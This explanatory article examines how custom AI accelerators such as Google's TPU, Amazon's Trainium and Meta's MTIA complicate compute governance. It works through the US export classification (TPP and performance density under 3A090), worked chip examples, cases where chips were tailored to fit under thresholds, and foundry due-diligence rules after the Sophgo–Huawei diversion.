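# Custom AI chips and compute governance

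## What compute governance asks of a chip, and what changes when the user designs it

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing hardware it needs. Developers train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips whose circuits suit the arithmetic of neural networks, and a leading model takes tens of thousands of them working together. Knowing where those chips are and who holds them therefore helps a good deal in identifying who could build such a model. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, already requires licences for many exports of advanced AI chips. Researchers have proposed further measures, such as chip registers, requirements that cloud companies report large training runs, and functions inside the chip that report or limit its use.

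Most of these rules and proposals date from when Nvidia supplied most of the chips. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are merchant chips, which it designs for sale to any buyer. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI now have custom chips, which are accelerators that each firm designs, usually with a partner, mainly for its own use. Examples are Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium. Much of compute governance applies when a seller hands chips to a buyer, and many custom chips are never sold this way.

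### Why chips became a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute governance. It starts from the three technical inputs to an AI model, which are data, algorithms and compute (short for computing power). Data and algorithms are information, so people can copy them for almost nothing and share them without giving anything up. The paper derives most of its argument from the fact that chips are physical objects.

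Large-scale training is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre with power and cooling to match. Compute is excludable because suppliers can withhold chips, while no one can take back a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure each one's speed, memory size and data transfer rate to neighbouring chips. Very few companies can also make advanced chips, so supply is concentrated. Sastry and colleagues rated the inputs to AI on these four properties, and compute scored high on all of them. Data, algorithms and trained models all scored low on detectability.

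They then described three ways a regulator could use such an input. It could gain visibility by estimating who is able to train a frontier model from who has the hardware. It could control allocation, steering hardware towards some projects or countries and away from others. It could also enforce rules by denying access to the machines to developers who break them.

The paper acknowledges several limits to compute governance. A single copy of a finished model runs on few chips, so controlling hardware does little once somebody has stolen or published the model. Some small, specialised models may be dangerous without needing a large cluster. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires. Controls also give the people subject to them a reason to evade them or build their own supply chain, and close monitoring can threaten privacy and concentrate power in whoever does the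 monitoring. For these reasons, the paper proposes governing only industrial-scale computing.

Concentration matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests, because it makes the other properties usable. Counting chips is easy when one firm sells them and one factory makes them. At the time, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. TSMC of Taiwan held about 90% of contract manufacturing for the finer grades of chip in 2020, with Samsung holding the rest, and one Dutch company, ASML, made all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Sastry and colleagues noted that this concentration could change, and that governability might change with it. Custom chips have since greatly changed the concentration in design, but have hardly affected it in manufacturing or extreme-ultraviolet machines.

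### From design to data centre

An Nvidia GPU begins as a design, a set of files that describes billions of transistors. Nvidia owns no chip factory. It sends the files to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and for advanced accelerators the foundry is nearly always TSMC. There the design becomes a die, a small rectangle of silicon. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, meanwhile stack memory chips into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging then joins die and memory on a shared base. TSMC's version of this step goes by the name of CoWoS, and in the spring of 2026 it limited supply more tightly than the making of the silicon did, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). (ASIC, for application-specific integrated circuit, is the trade's usual term for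 a custom chip.)

A server maker mounts the finished GPUs on boards and in racks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, explains in its account of chip ownership that Nvidia often reaches its final customers through server makers or other distributors. The buyer may be a cloud company, a government or a start-up, and it may use the servers itself or rent them out by the hour. Four or five firms can stand between Nvidia and the engineer who starts a training run. Every handover leaves an invoice that an investigator can ask for, but it also creates an opportunity for diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that its licence does not cover.

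A TPU follows the same production path as far as the packaging line. Google designs it with Broadcom, a US chip company that has worked on seven generations of TPU. The Taiwanese firm MediaTek also worked on the seventh, Ironwood. These design partners help turn Google's architecture into a chip that a foundry can make. Broadcom also books the packaging capacity. Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's share of CoWoS capacity at about 60%, Broadcom's at 15% and that of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in merchant chips, at 11%, and did not list Google. TSMC's order book therefore probably lists many TPUs under Broadcom's name, although Broadcom will never run them.

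Amazon does more of the work in-house through Annapurna Labs, which develops Trainium with support from outside partners such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI's data on chip components. Microsoft has used Marvell for its Maia chip. Tom's Hardware estimated in May that Broadcom and Marvell together controlled about 95% of the custom AI chip co-design business. JPMorgan put their share at about 90% in September, with Broadcom alone at 80% to 85%, according to 李, in *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU，博通TPU“供应链隐身”不代表订单存疑*. Broadcom is therefore close to being the dominant design partner in a supply chain that no longer has a single dominant designer.

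After packaging, Google's custom chip does not pass through a distributor or reseller. A firm still assembles the boards and racks, but it works to Google's order and has no stock to sell on. As long as Google keeps the chip, the company that designed it also owns it, houses it and trains models on it through its AI division.

When a firm designs chips for its own use, fewer people handle them, so fewer have the chance to divert them. But an overseer has fewer records to check. A sale to an outsider leaves records with both the seller and the buyer, which an investigator can compare. If a chip never leaves the firm, the only independent records are upstream, with the design partner, the foundry and the memory suppliers. Investors already face this problem. JPMorgan's analysts conceded that outsiders find it hard to trace TPU orders and shipments in full, but argued that this was no sign of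 weak demand, since Broadcom has a five-year supply agreement with Google. That may well reassure shareholders, but it doesn't help an overseer who needs to know how many chips exist.

The upstream steps are also the ones that merchant and custom chips share. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (October 2026) described bottlenecks moving to a few components, including HBM, a special glass fabric and the layered boards on which packages sit. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all compete for these parts. An overseer who wants to watch every kind of accelerator from one place would do it at these upstream steps, well before anything becomes a product.

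A check at TSMC would miss chips made at other foundries. Samsung, the second foundry, has a $16.5 billion deal to make a chip for Tesla, and *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* (Martindale, 2026) names it as the reported manufacturer of a chip that the AI developer Anthropic is helping to design. Adding Samsung would still leave only two foundries to check, but China is a larger gap. Huawei has its Ascend 910C made at SMIC, a Chinese foundry, where only about a fifth of the output was usable as of May. Analysts nevertheless expect domestic chips to fill 90% of China's demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

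### Sold to anyone, kept at home, or shared out

"Custom" describes who a chip is for when its design begins. What happens to the finished chip matters more for oversight, and three arrangements currently coexist.

Some chip designers sell to anyone the law allows. Nvidia sells its GPUs this way, whose newest generation is Rubin, and AMD sells its Instinct line, whose main buyers in 2024 were Meta and Microsoft. Huawei also sells its Ascend chips, though Epoch AI found no evidence of significant sales outside China.

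Other firms keep the chips they design. Meta uses hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips for inference, the running of finished models, on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft deployed Maia 200 in its own data centres in January 2026, where its uses have included running models from another company, OpenAI. OpenAI's first chip is also meant for its designer's own use, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom had begun to ship it by September. Tesla gave up an earlier design for training and is concentrating on two inference chips, AI5 and AI6. Anthropic's chip, still in development, would also be for its own use.

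Meta and Microsoft still make far fewer custom chips than Google and Amazon do, according to Epoch AI's comparison of the four companies' holdings.

Google and Amazon have a third arrangement, in which a firm designs a chip for itself and then rents or sells it to others. Amazon rents out Trainium. By October 2025, about 500,000 second-generation Trainium chips were running for Anthropic at one site in Indiana, and OpenAI has a deal for two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Google has rented out TPUs through its cloud for years and has recently begun making them available outside it. In a single week of October 2026, OpenAI said that it planned to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first large cloud company outside Google to offer them, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

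Google can keep a TPU, rent it out or sell it without changing the silicon, and it can make that commercial decision within a quarter. A rule that exempts chips "for internal use" would have to cover what happens when the use stops being internal. Rental also separates a chip's owner from its user, even when no chip moves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the firms that regulators most want to watch, get almost all their compute from cloud companies.

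### How large the custom share is

By number of chips, custom designs are about to overtake GPUs. DIGITIMES forecasts that 25.95 million high-end accelerators will ship to cloud data centres in 2027, of which 15.26 million, or 59%, will be custom. Its growth rates imply a custom share of about 46% in 2026. JPMorgan's figures, as 李 reports them, are slightly lower, at 41% for 2026 and 54% for 2027. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to remain the largest vendor in 2027, with 35.1% of units to Google's 30.9%.

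Nvidia's lead is larger when measured by computing power. The usual measure is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mixed stock of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. An Ironwood TPU has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on specifications, and real performance can differ.

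Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* reports that Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Nvidia's share was 65.5%, and Google and Amazon together had a little over a quarter. The figures omit Meta and Microsoft, so they slightly understate the share of custom chips.

The two measures disagree partly because chips differ in speed. Trainium3 performs about 2,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, Ironwood about 4,600 trillion and Nvidia's Blackwell about 5,000 trillion, yet each counts as one chip. This matters because a register of chips would record how many there are, while most risk arguments concern how much computing power they provide.

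Custom chips' share of computing power is growing. Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to two million H100s. That was twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, and about twice what Google shipped in the last quarter of 2025. In mid-November, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) still put Nvidia at about three-fifths of AI computing power, which leaves at most two-fifths for all custom chips, AMD and Huawei together. But on 30 November, DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) forecast that TPU servers would make up more than 40% of all AI servers shipped in 2027, ahead of Nvidia's. Designers put different numbers of chips into a server, so counting servers is an even rougher measure of computing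 power than counting chips.

Some analysts think the rivalry between custom chips and Nvidia's is exaggerated. Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Christopher Cytera argued that in-house chips complement Nvidia's and serve cloud companies mainly as a way to cut costs and bargain. There is good evidence that the chips are complementary. Meta says MTIA does not replace GPUs, and in February 2026 it agreed to take millions more AI chips from Nvidia. Microsoft still buys from Nvidia and AMD. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's shipments to rise by 18% in 2027 even as its share falls. The claim that in-house chips are mainly for cutting costs and bargaining fits less well with the strong outside demand for TPUs. For an overseer, the important point is that custom chips add to merchant chips, so the existing problems of resale and smuggling remain.

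### More designs, fewer owners for each

Custom chips are complicating the technical side of oversight, because the few very large firms designing them keep adding new designs instead of each settling on one standard part. Google's eighth-generation TPU is the first to come in separate chips for different kinds of work, the 8t and the 8i (Martin, 2026, *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026*). In March 2026, Meta announced four new generations of MTIA for deployment through 2027, at a pace of about one every six months. OpenAI has gone from no chip to one, and Anthropic is on the way to having its own. The hardware database in Epoch AI's *AI chips* now covers more than 180 accelerators.

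That last number overstates the burden. The database covers the whole deep-learning era, and many designs never see wide use. Tesla disbanded the team behind its Dojo training chip in August 2025, and Microsoft's first Maia reportedly never ran production AI services at scale. Shipments are also concentrated. DIGITIMES forecasts that Nvidia and Google will together ship about 66% of all high-end accelerators in 2027. Many of the custom designs also go through the same few companies. In September, Broadcom's chief executive described rising shipments of TPUs for Google, Ironwood TPUs for Anthropic, and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

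When users design their own chips, each design has fewer owners. Nvidia's five largest customers brought in just over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, and revenue from its many other customers was growing faster. MTIA and Maia chips each have a single owner. The TPU had one for most of its history and is now gaining more. Ownership of AI compute as a whole is also becoming more concentrated, and Epoch AI estimates that five companies held 71% of it at the end of 2025.

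The number of designs and the number of owners affect different kinds of work. Each new design requires technical effort, because somebody has to learn what the chip can do, whether its links to other chips matter, and whether a check that works on an Nvidia GPU also works on this chip. Each additional owner requires legal and investigative effort, because there is another company to license, inspect or question. Nvidia GPUs have few designs and thousands of owners, while custom chips used only by the companies that design them would have many designs and perhaps a dozen owners, all large and well known, and most of them American. Both kinds exist in late 2026, along with the TPU and Trainium, which have few designs, one designer each and a growing number of outside users.

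### The overseer's tasks

Before a chip is first exported, someone has to classify it by measuring its performance and deciding which rules apply, even if its owner never publishes a data sheet or sets a price. At the foundry, someone has to screen the order and find out who the chips are for, even though the order may be in a design partner's name. Once the chips are installed, an overseer needs a way to verify that they are where the owner says they are. That task is quite different for a chip that has never left Google's buildings than for one Google has sold to another company's data centre.

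People can also use chips they don't own, so an overseer has to decide who may rent computing power and how cloud companies should check their customers. Laws that apply above a certain size of training run require counting the compute a firm holds and uses, across several kinds of chip whose specifications are hard to compare. Some proposals would build reporting or limits into the hardware, which raises the question of who could make a company add them to a chip it designs for itself. When one company designs the chips, runs them, trains models on them and reports the totals, the overseer needs a way to check those reports.

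## Classify a custom chip under the export rules

US export regulations sort controlled goods into numbered categories, and a product's category largely determines which destinations require an export licence. Advanced AI chips belong in category 3A090. The exporter normally classifies the product itself, though it can ask BIS for a ruling. To classify an accelerator, the exporter calculates the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density and compares them with a set of thresholds. TPP measures how much arithmetic the chip can do, and performance density measures how much it can do per square millimetre of silicon.

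The full wording of the category appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction notice. In November 2026, BIS issued a much larger rule that changed the list of countries that require a licence and the evidence that foundries must show. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of that rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to the performance thresholds, so the 2025 figures appear to still apply.

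### How the two figures work

An AI chip spends most of its time on one step, in which it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Engineers call the step a multiply-accumulate and by convention count it as two operations. BIS builds TPP from it:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies. Data sheets usually count each multiply-accumulate as two operations already, so an exporter can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length to get the TPP. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

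The formula includes the bit length because chips process short numbers faster. A circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers can often multiply 8-bit ones at twice the rate, so the operation count alone would make the same chip look twice as powerful in the shorter format. Multiplying the count by the bit length cancels most of the difference. If a chip still scores differently at different lengths, the rules use its highest score.

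Many data sheets also give a "sparse" rate, which a chip reaches only when many of the numbers are zeros that it can skip. BIS uses the ordinary, or dense, rate. If a chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPP, so dividing one large core into several small ones does not lower the chip's total.

The rules also use performance density, which stops a company from escaping the controls by dividing a design into separate chips. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a company could in principle make the same circuits as four smaller chips, each with a TPP below 4,000, and let the buyer wire them together. But each chip would have a quarter of the H100's performance on a quarter of its area, so its density would still be about 19. Only dies with non-planar transistors,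 the three-dimensional kind found in all advanced processes, count towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

### The thresholds

BIS sorts AI processors into a stricter tier, 3A090.a, and a milder one, 3A090.b. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets the criteria in either of that tier's two rows below.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
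|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

A chip with a TPP below 1,600 falls outside both tiers, whatever its density. Between 1,600 and 2,400, it falls outside them only if its density is below 3.2, and between 2,400 and 4,800, only if its density is below 1.6. The 1.6 limit is very hard to meet because a chip with a TPP of 4,000 would need more than 2,500 square millimetres of logic, about three times the largest die that standard equipment can print in one piece.

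The tiers differ mainly in their licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without an individual licence. In the 2025 text, data-centre chips in 3A090.b, but not those in 3A090.a, could qualify for an exception that requires only advance notice to BIS for some destinations.

Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory with more than two gigabytes a second of bandwidth per square millimetre of its package. It does not apply to memory that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing. An exporter therefore classifies a finished GPU or TPU by its processor.

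A chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls into either processor tier only if it is "designed or marketed" for use in data centres. This excludes many graphics cards for home computers. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall under 3A090.a whatever their purpose, although those not designed or marketed for data centres can qualify for exceptions.

The word "or" in that phrase means that a custom chip can fall into the category without being marketed. Meta doesn't market its MTIA chips to anyone, but they fall into it because Meta designed them for its data centres. A modest inference chip that a car maker designed for its vehicles and later installed in a data centre would be harder to classify. The note's test is design and marketing, so the firm could argue that the chip remained outside the category. Without the advertisements that would help to settle such an argument for a merchant chip, an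 official would have to rely on the firm's design records and on where it installed the first production chips.

### Four chips through the procedure

The calculation is short when the specifications are known. All four chips below fall under 3A090.a, but one meets a different criterion from the other three.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations a second | TPP | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
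| Nvidia H100 | about 1,979 trillion | about 15,800 | not needed | 3A090.a |
| Google Ironwood TPU | about 4,614 trillion | about 36,900 | not needed | 3A090.a |
| Amazon Trainium3 | about 2,500 trillion | about 20,000 | not needed | 3A090.a |
| Meta MTIA, second chip | about 354 trillion | about 2,800 | about 6.7 | 3A090.a |

Nvidia advertises nearly 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100, but that is the sparse rate. The export calculation uses the dense rate, which is half as high, at 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length of 8 gives 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

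Ironwood and Trainium3 are further above the threshold. A TPP of 4,800 or more is enough by itself to classify a chip, so an exporter does not need to know the die area of either one. This helps because companies that design chips for their own use have little reason to publish die sizes.

Meta's second MTIA chip, built to run the models that rank posts and advertisements, falls in the same tier as Ironwood, which has 13 times its TPP. The Meta chip performs 354 trillion operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,832. That is less than a fifth of the H100's TPP and far below 4,800. The chip still falls in that tier because its TPP is above 1,600 and its density is above 5.92. Its die measures about 421 square millimetres, and dividing 2,832 by 421 gives a density of about 6.7. On a die of 479 square millimetres, about 14% larger, the same circuits would have fallen into 3A090.b.

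A chip's classification depends on what it can do, even if it now only sorts advertisements, and its owner can change the software at any time. This result may seem harsh, since BIS's November 2026 rule exempted commercial recommender systems from a new control on rented computing power on the ground that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The density test also works as it should here, because a buyer could connect a large number of these chips. But the test doesn't show whether they would train a large model well, since TPP takes no account of memory or of the links between chips.

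### When a company exports to itself

The thresholds apply regardless of who designed a chip or whether anyone sold it. BIS's list of covered types includes GPUs, application-specific integrated circuits and "tensor processing units". In practice, "tensor processing unit" is the name of Google's product, but BIS uses it for a type of chip and names no company. Sending a chip abroad is an export even without a sale, so Google exports TPUs when it ships them from the United States to its own data centre in another country.

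TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so some of them may reach an overseas data centre without entering the United States. They remain under US rules because of the foreign direct product rule. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* explains that this rule extends US controls to some foreign-made goods if they, or the equipment that produced them, are the direct product of US technology or software. When BIS revised the regulations in November, it kept the worldwide reach of its version of the rule for advanced chips.

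Whether the exporter needs a licence then depends on the destination. The current list of destinations comes from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule removed a worldwide licence requirement that the government had never enforced. Exporters still need licences for three groups of countries that BIS already restricted, including a group under a US arms embargo that contains China. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion.

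For those five countries, BIS made an exception that suits the largest designers of custom chips. The new requirement does not apply if the recipient or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Google can therefore send Ironwood TPUs to its own site in Singapore if it meets those reporting requirements, while a Singaporean cloud company that buys the same chips needs a licence. The exception doesn't extend to the three older groups. Saudi Arabia belongs to one of them, so Google would face the same licence requirement as any other exporter if it wanted to put the TPUs in a data centre there.

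The export rules still apply to custom chips on boards or in racks, which is how they usually ship. In October 2023, BIS added paragraphs to nine other categories, which include products such as computers and networking equipment, to cover items that contain a controlled chip (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A rack's classification therefore depends on the figures for the chip inside it.

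The owner of a chip in the United States doesn't need to classify it for export until they want to move it out of the country. Amazon can run Trainium chips in Indiana indefinitely without applying for an export licence. Export classification is therefore a poor basis for a register of all the chips a company holds, even though the total processing performance (TPP) formula would work just as well for chips that stay in the United States.

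### The missing data sheet

To calculate a chip's TPP, an exporter must use the highest rate that is theoretically possible, which BIS assumes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. Anybody can look that up for an H100, but a chip that its designer never markets may have no brochure, and its manual may be an internal document.

As of August 2026, applicants had to state the total TPP of each AI item on the licence application and attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, according to federal regulations reposted by CustomsMobile. With a custom chip, the company that states the TPP may be the only one that knows how the chip works. An official also learns less from the purchase order when a company ships equipment to its own subsidiary, because the company is on both sides of the contract.

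Marketing also discourages a seller from understating a chip's speed. Nvidia would lose sales if it advertised an H100 as slower than it is, and thousands of customers would notice when they ran their own tests. A firm that keeps its chips for its own use has no chip sales to lose, and outsiders can't easily check the speed it reports.

In practice, the gap is narrower than it sounds. Google and Amazon publish peak speeds for the chips they rent out, since cloud customers want to know what they are paying for. Meta has described its second MTIA chip in enough detail for an outsider to calculate both figures. The problem is more serious for chips that only their designer will use, such as OpenAI's first, because the designer can then choose whether to publish anything.

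Most errors would also make no difference to the classification of a large chip. Google would have to understate Ironwood's speed by 87% to get its TPP below 4,800, and the chip would probably still fail the density test. Much smaller errors could change the classification of a chip like Meta's. Understating its speed by 12%, or overstating its area by 14%, would move it from 3A090.a to 3A090.b. Meta would have to understate the speed by about 44% to claim a TPP below 1,600 and leave 3A090 altogether. Private specifications therefore deserve the closest attention for smaller chips, with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, which are more likely to be inference chips than training chips.

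Each new design, such as the coming generations of MTIA, needs a new calculation, but an official with reliable inputs can do it in minutes.

### Designing to fit under a threshold

Officials have often had the opposite problem with merchant chips, because the specifications were public and accurate but Nvidia had chosen them to fit the rules.

Under the original rule of October 2022, 3A090 covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia kept the H100's arithmetic speed, slowed its links to other chips and sold the result in China as the H800. BIS later concluded that chips of this kind offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on H800s. In October 2023, BIS replaced the original criteria with the current 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Slower links no longer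 exempted a chip, and the H800, which has the same TPP as the H100, fell into the stricter tier.

Nvidia then designed the H20 around the new thresholds. The chip could do about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gave it a TPP of 2,368. At a TPP of 2,400, a density of 1.6 would have been enough to put it in 3A090.b, but at 2,368 the density only had to stay below 3.2. Nvidia brought the density to about 2.9 by using a die as large as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, and switching off much of its arithmetic capacity. The rule did not measure memory speed, which matters a great deal when a finished model generates text, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's.

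A company that designs a chip for its own data centres, and does not sell to China, has little reason to weaken it to fit under an export threshold. Google would gain no Chinese customers by weakening Ironwood, and it would have a worse chip in its own data centres. An official can therefore usually assume that the specifications of such a chip were chosen for engineering reasons. This is an advantage of custom chips, because designing a chip to fit under a threshold is legal and BIS can respond only by writing a new rule.

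The advantage depends on the business model. Google now sells TPUs to others, and if it wanted buyers in restricted countries, it would face some of the same temptations as Nvidia. A Chinese company that orders a custom chip from a foreign foundry has a strong motive to keep the chip below the thresholds, or to claim that it has. This is one reason BIS tells foundries to presume that advanced chips belong in 3A090.a unless certain evidence shows otherwise.

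The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since made tailoring harder in the one area where it has relaxed its policy on China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China and Macau. BIS now reviews applications case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit covers a quality of the H20 that TPP does not measure. These limits affect only how BIS reviews an application, and the chips remain classified under 3A090.

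BIS restricted the policy to chips that were already commercially available in the United States when it published the rule, so companies could not qualify by designing new chips just below the two new limits. It also capped exports of each product to China and Macau at half the total TPP that the seller had shipped to US customers for use there in the United States. A chip made only for China would have no US sales, so its cap would be zero.

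The same cap excludes most custom chips, though BIS probably wasn't targeting them. The cap is half of what a firm has shipped to customers, so a firm that keeps all its chips has a cap of zero. Trainium3's TPP of about 20,000 is just under the limit, but Amazon rents out Trainium instead of shipping it to customers, so on a plain reading Amazon could not use the policy.

### Checking a stated figure

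The January 2026 rule also contains the most developed procedure for checking an exporter's numbers. Before any shipment leaves for China or Macau under the new policy, an independent laboratory must confirm the chip's TPP, its memory bandwidth, the capacity of the memory in its package and the speed of its connections to other chips. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the transaction. It picks a representative sample of the batch to test. The exporter must also state the chip's power draw at its maximum TPP and explain any change to the specifications since launch.

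BIS does not require these tests when a company sends custom chips to its own data centre in, say, Singapore. It could use the same method, but custom chips would be harder to test than Nvidia GPUs, which engineers all over the world know how to program. A custom chip may run only on its designer's own software, and the laboratory might not notice if that software limited the chip's performance.

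If a sample chip runs faster than its stated peak in a speed test, the stated figure is wrong. The official learns less from a slower result, because TPP is a theoretical maximum and no program keeps every multiplier busy all the time. The designer may also have set a low clock speed that it can raise later.

The chip's design gives a better estimate, because an official who knows how many multiply-accumulate units it has, and how many times a second each one works, can calculate the peak without running anything. Google's first TPU, which it began using in 2015, had 65,536 such units for 8-bit numbers and ran at 700 million cycles a second. That makes about 46 trillion multiply-accumulates, or 92 trillion operations, a second, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of about 734. To do this for a new chip, BIS would need the designer's technical documents and ideally an engineer who could compare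 them with the layout that the foundry received. BIS could also roughly check the result against the chip's stated power consumption, since a chip that draws far more power than its claimed speed should require may have undeclared capacity.

Die area is easier to verify than speed. A laboratory can open a package and measure the dies, and the foundry knows their size because it made them. For a chip near the density threshold, either source provides one of the two inputs to the density calculation without the designer's help.

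For Ironwood or Trainium3, a rough estimate of TPP is enough to determine the tier. The exact figure matters more under BIS's November 2026 control on data centres that serve Chinese companies. That control adds up the TPP of many chips, so an understatement too small to change one chip's classification could still put a site's total below the limit.

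## Screen orders at the foundry

A foundry has to classify a chip before it ships the first batch, often knowing little beyond what the customer has told it. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made very large numbers of AI dies for Sophgo, a Chinese company that appeared to be an ordinary design customer. The dies ended up in processors from Huawei, which had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. The United States responded with a rule that makes foundries and packaging companies check orders from anyone who designs an advanced chip, including companies that design AI chips for their own use.

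### How Huawei got dies from TSMC

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote in a letter to BIS in August that Sophgo ordered the dies as if they were its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. The scheme came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, found that TSMC had made a key computing die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C.

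Estimates of the number of chips differ. In December 2025, Moolenaar wrote of "nearly three million chips" made for a Huawei shell company, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chinese Chip Production Lags Far Behind U.S. Thanks To American Export Controls* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives a figure of more than two million and describes it as an allegation. Both figures probably count dies. A 910C contains two dies, so three million would be enough for at most 1.5 million 910Cs. Moolenaar's August letter cites an estimate that the wafers were worth about $500 million. That is roughly $170 to $250 per die, a small part of the price of a finished AI processor.

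TSMC has since cut ties with other firms over similar concerns, according to the same letter, and faces a potential penalty of $1 billion. Moolenaar praised the Commerce Department in December for holding TSMC accountable, but the following August he still described the penalty as potential. He complained then that a customer could lie about a chip's specifications and final user, but did not accuse TSMC of knowing where the dies would go.

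Sophgo would have looked to TSMC much like any other company ordering a custom chip, since it had a design and no factory. When Nvidia designed most AI chips, an order for a large AI die from a little-known customer was unusual. Such orders become less unusual as more companies design their own chips, which makes a front company harder to spot.

### Why the earlier checks failed

From October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A foundry that saw this combination had to investigate. If it still had doubts, it was supposed to ask BIS for guidance or apply for a licence.

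In January 2025, BIS explained why this had not been enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the performance thresholds in 3A090. A customer can also order a die just under the limit and hire a separate packaging company to build it into a more powerful product that the foundry never sees. Some contracts forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design files, and a chip's performance can be hard to predict even with them.

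BIS therefore based its new rule on facts that manufacturers can check. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and the foundry and the packager can together work out how many transistors the finished package contains. Neither fact depends on a data sheet or the designer's software, so a foundry can check a TPU as easily as a GPU.

### The presumption and how to overcome it

The foundry due diligence rule covers logic chips, which process data instead of storing it, if they are made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process or have non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packaging company exports such a chip, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a, the stricter tier for AI processors, and that it is meant for data centres. This presumption covers a wide range of products that have little to do with AI, such as phone processors.

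Only foundries and packaging companies have to make the presumption. Once Google has its finished TPUs, it classifies them in the ordinary way. The rule mainly affects shipments from a foundry to a chip's designer or to a packager, the stage at which TSMC lost track of the Sophgo dies.

A manufacturer can overcome the presumption if an approved or authorized designer gives it a data sheet or other statement of the chip's TPP and performance density, showing that the chip falls outside 3A090.a. BIS publishes a list of approved designers, which it compiles with other government agencies after reviewing each company's ownership, export record and ability to prevent diversion. Authorized designers are not on the list. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that BIS considers lower-risk, have no ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under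 a US arms embargo, and agree to supply information that the foundry passes to BIS.

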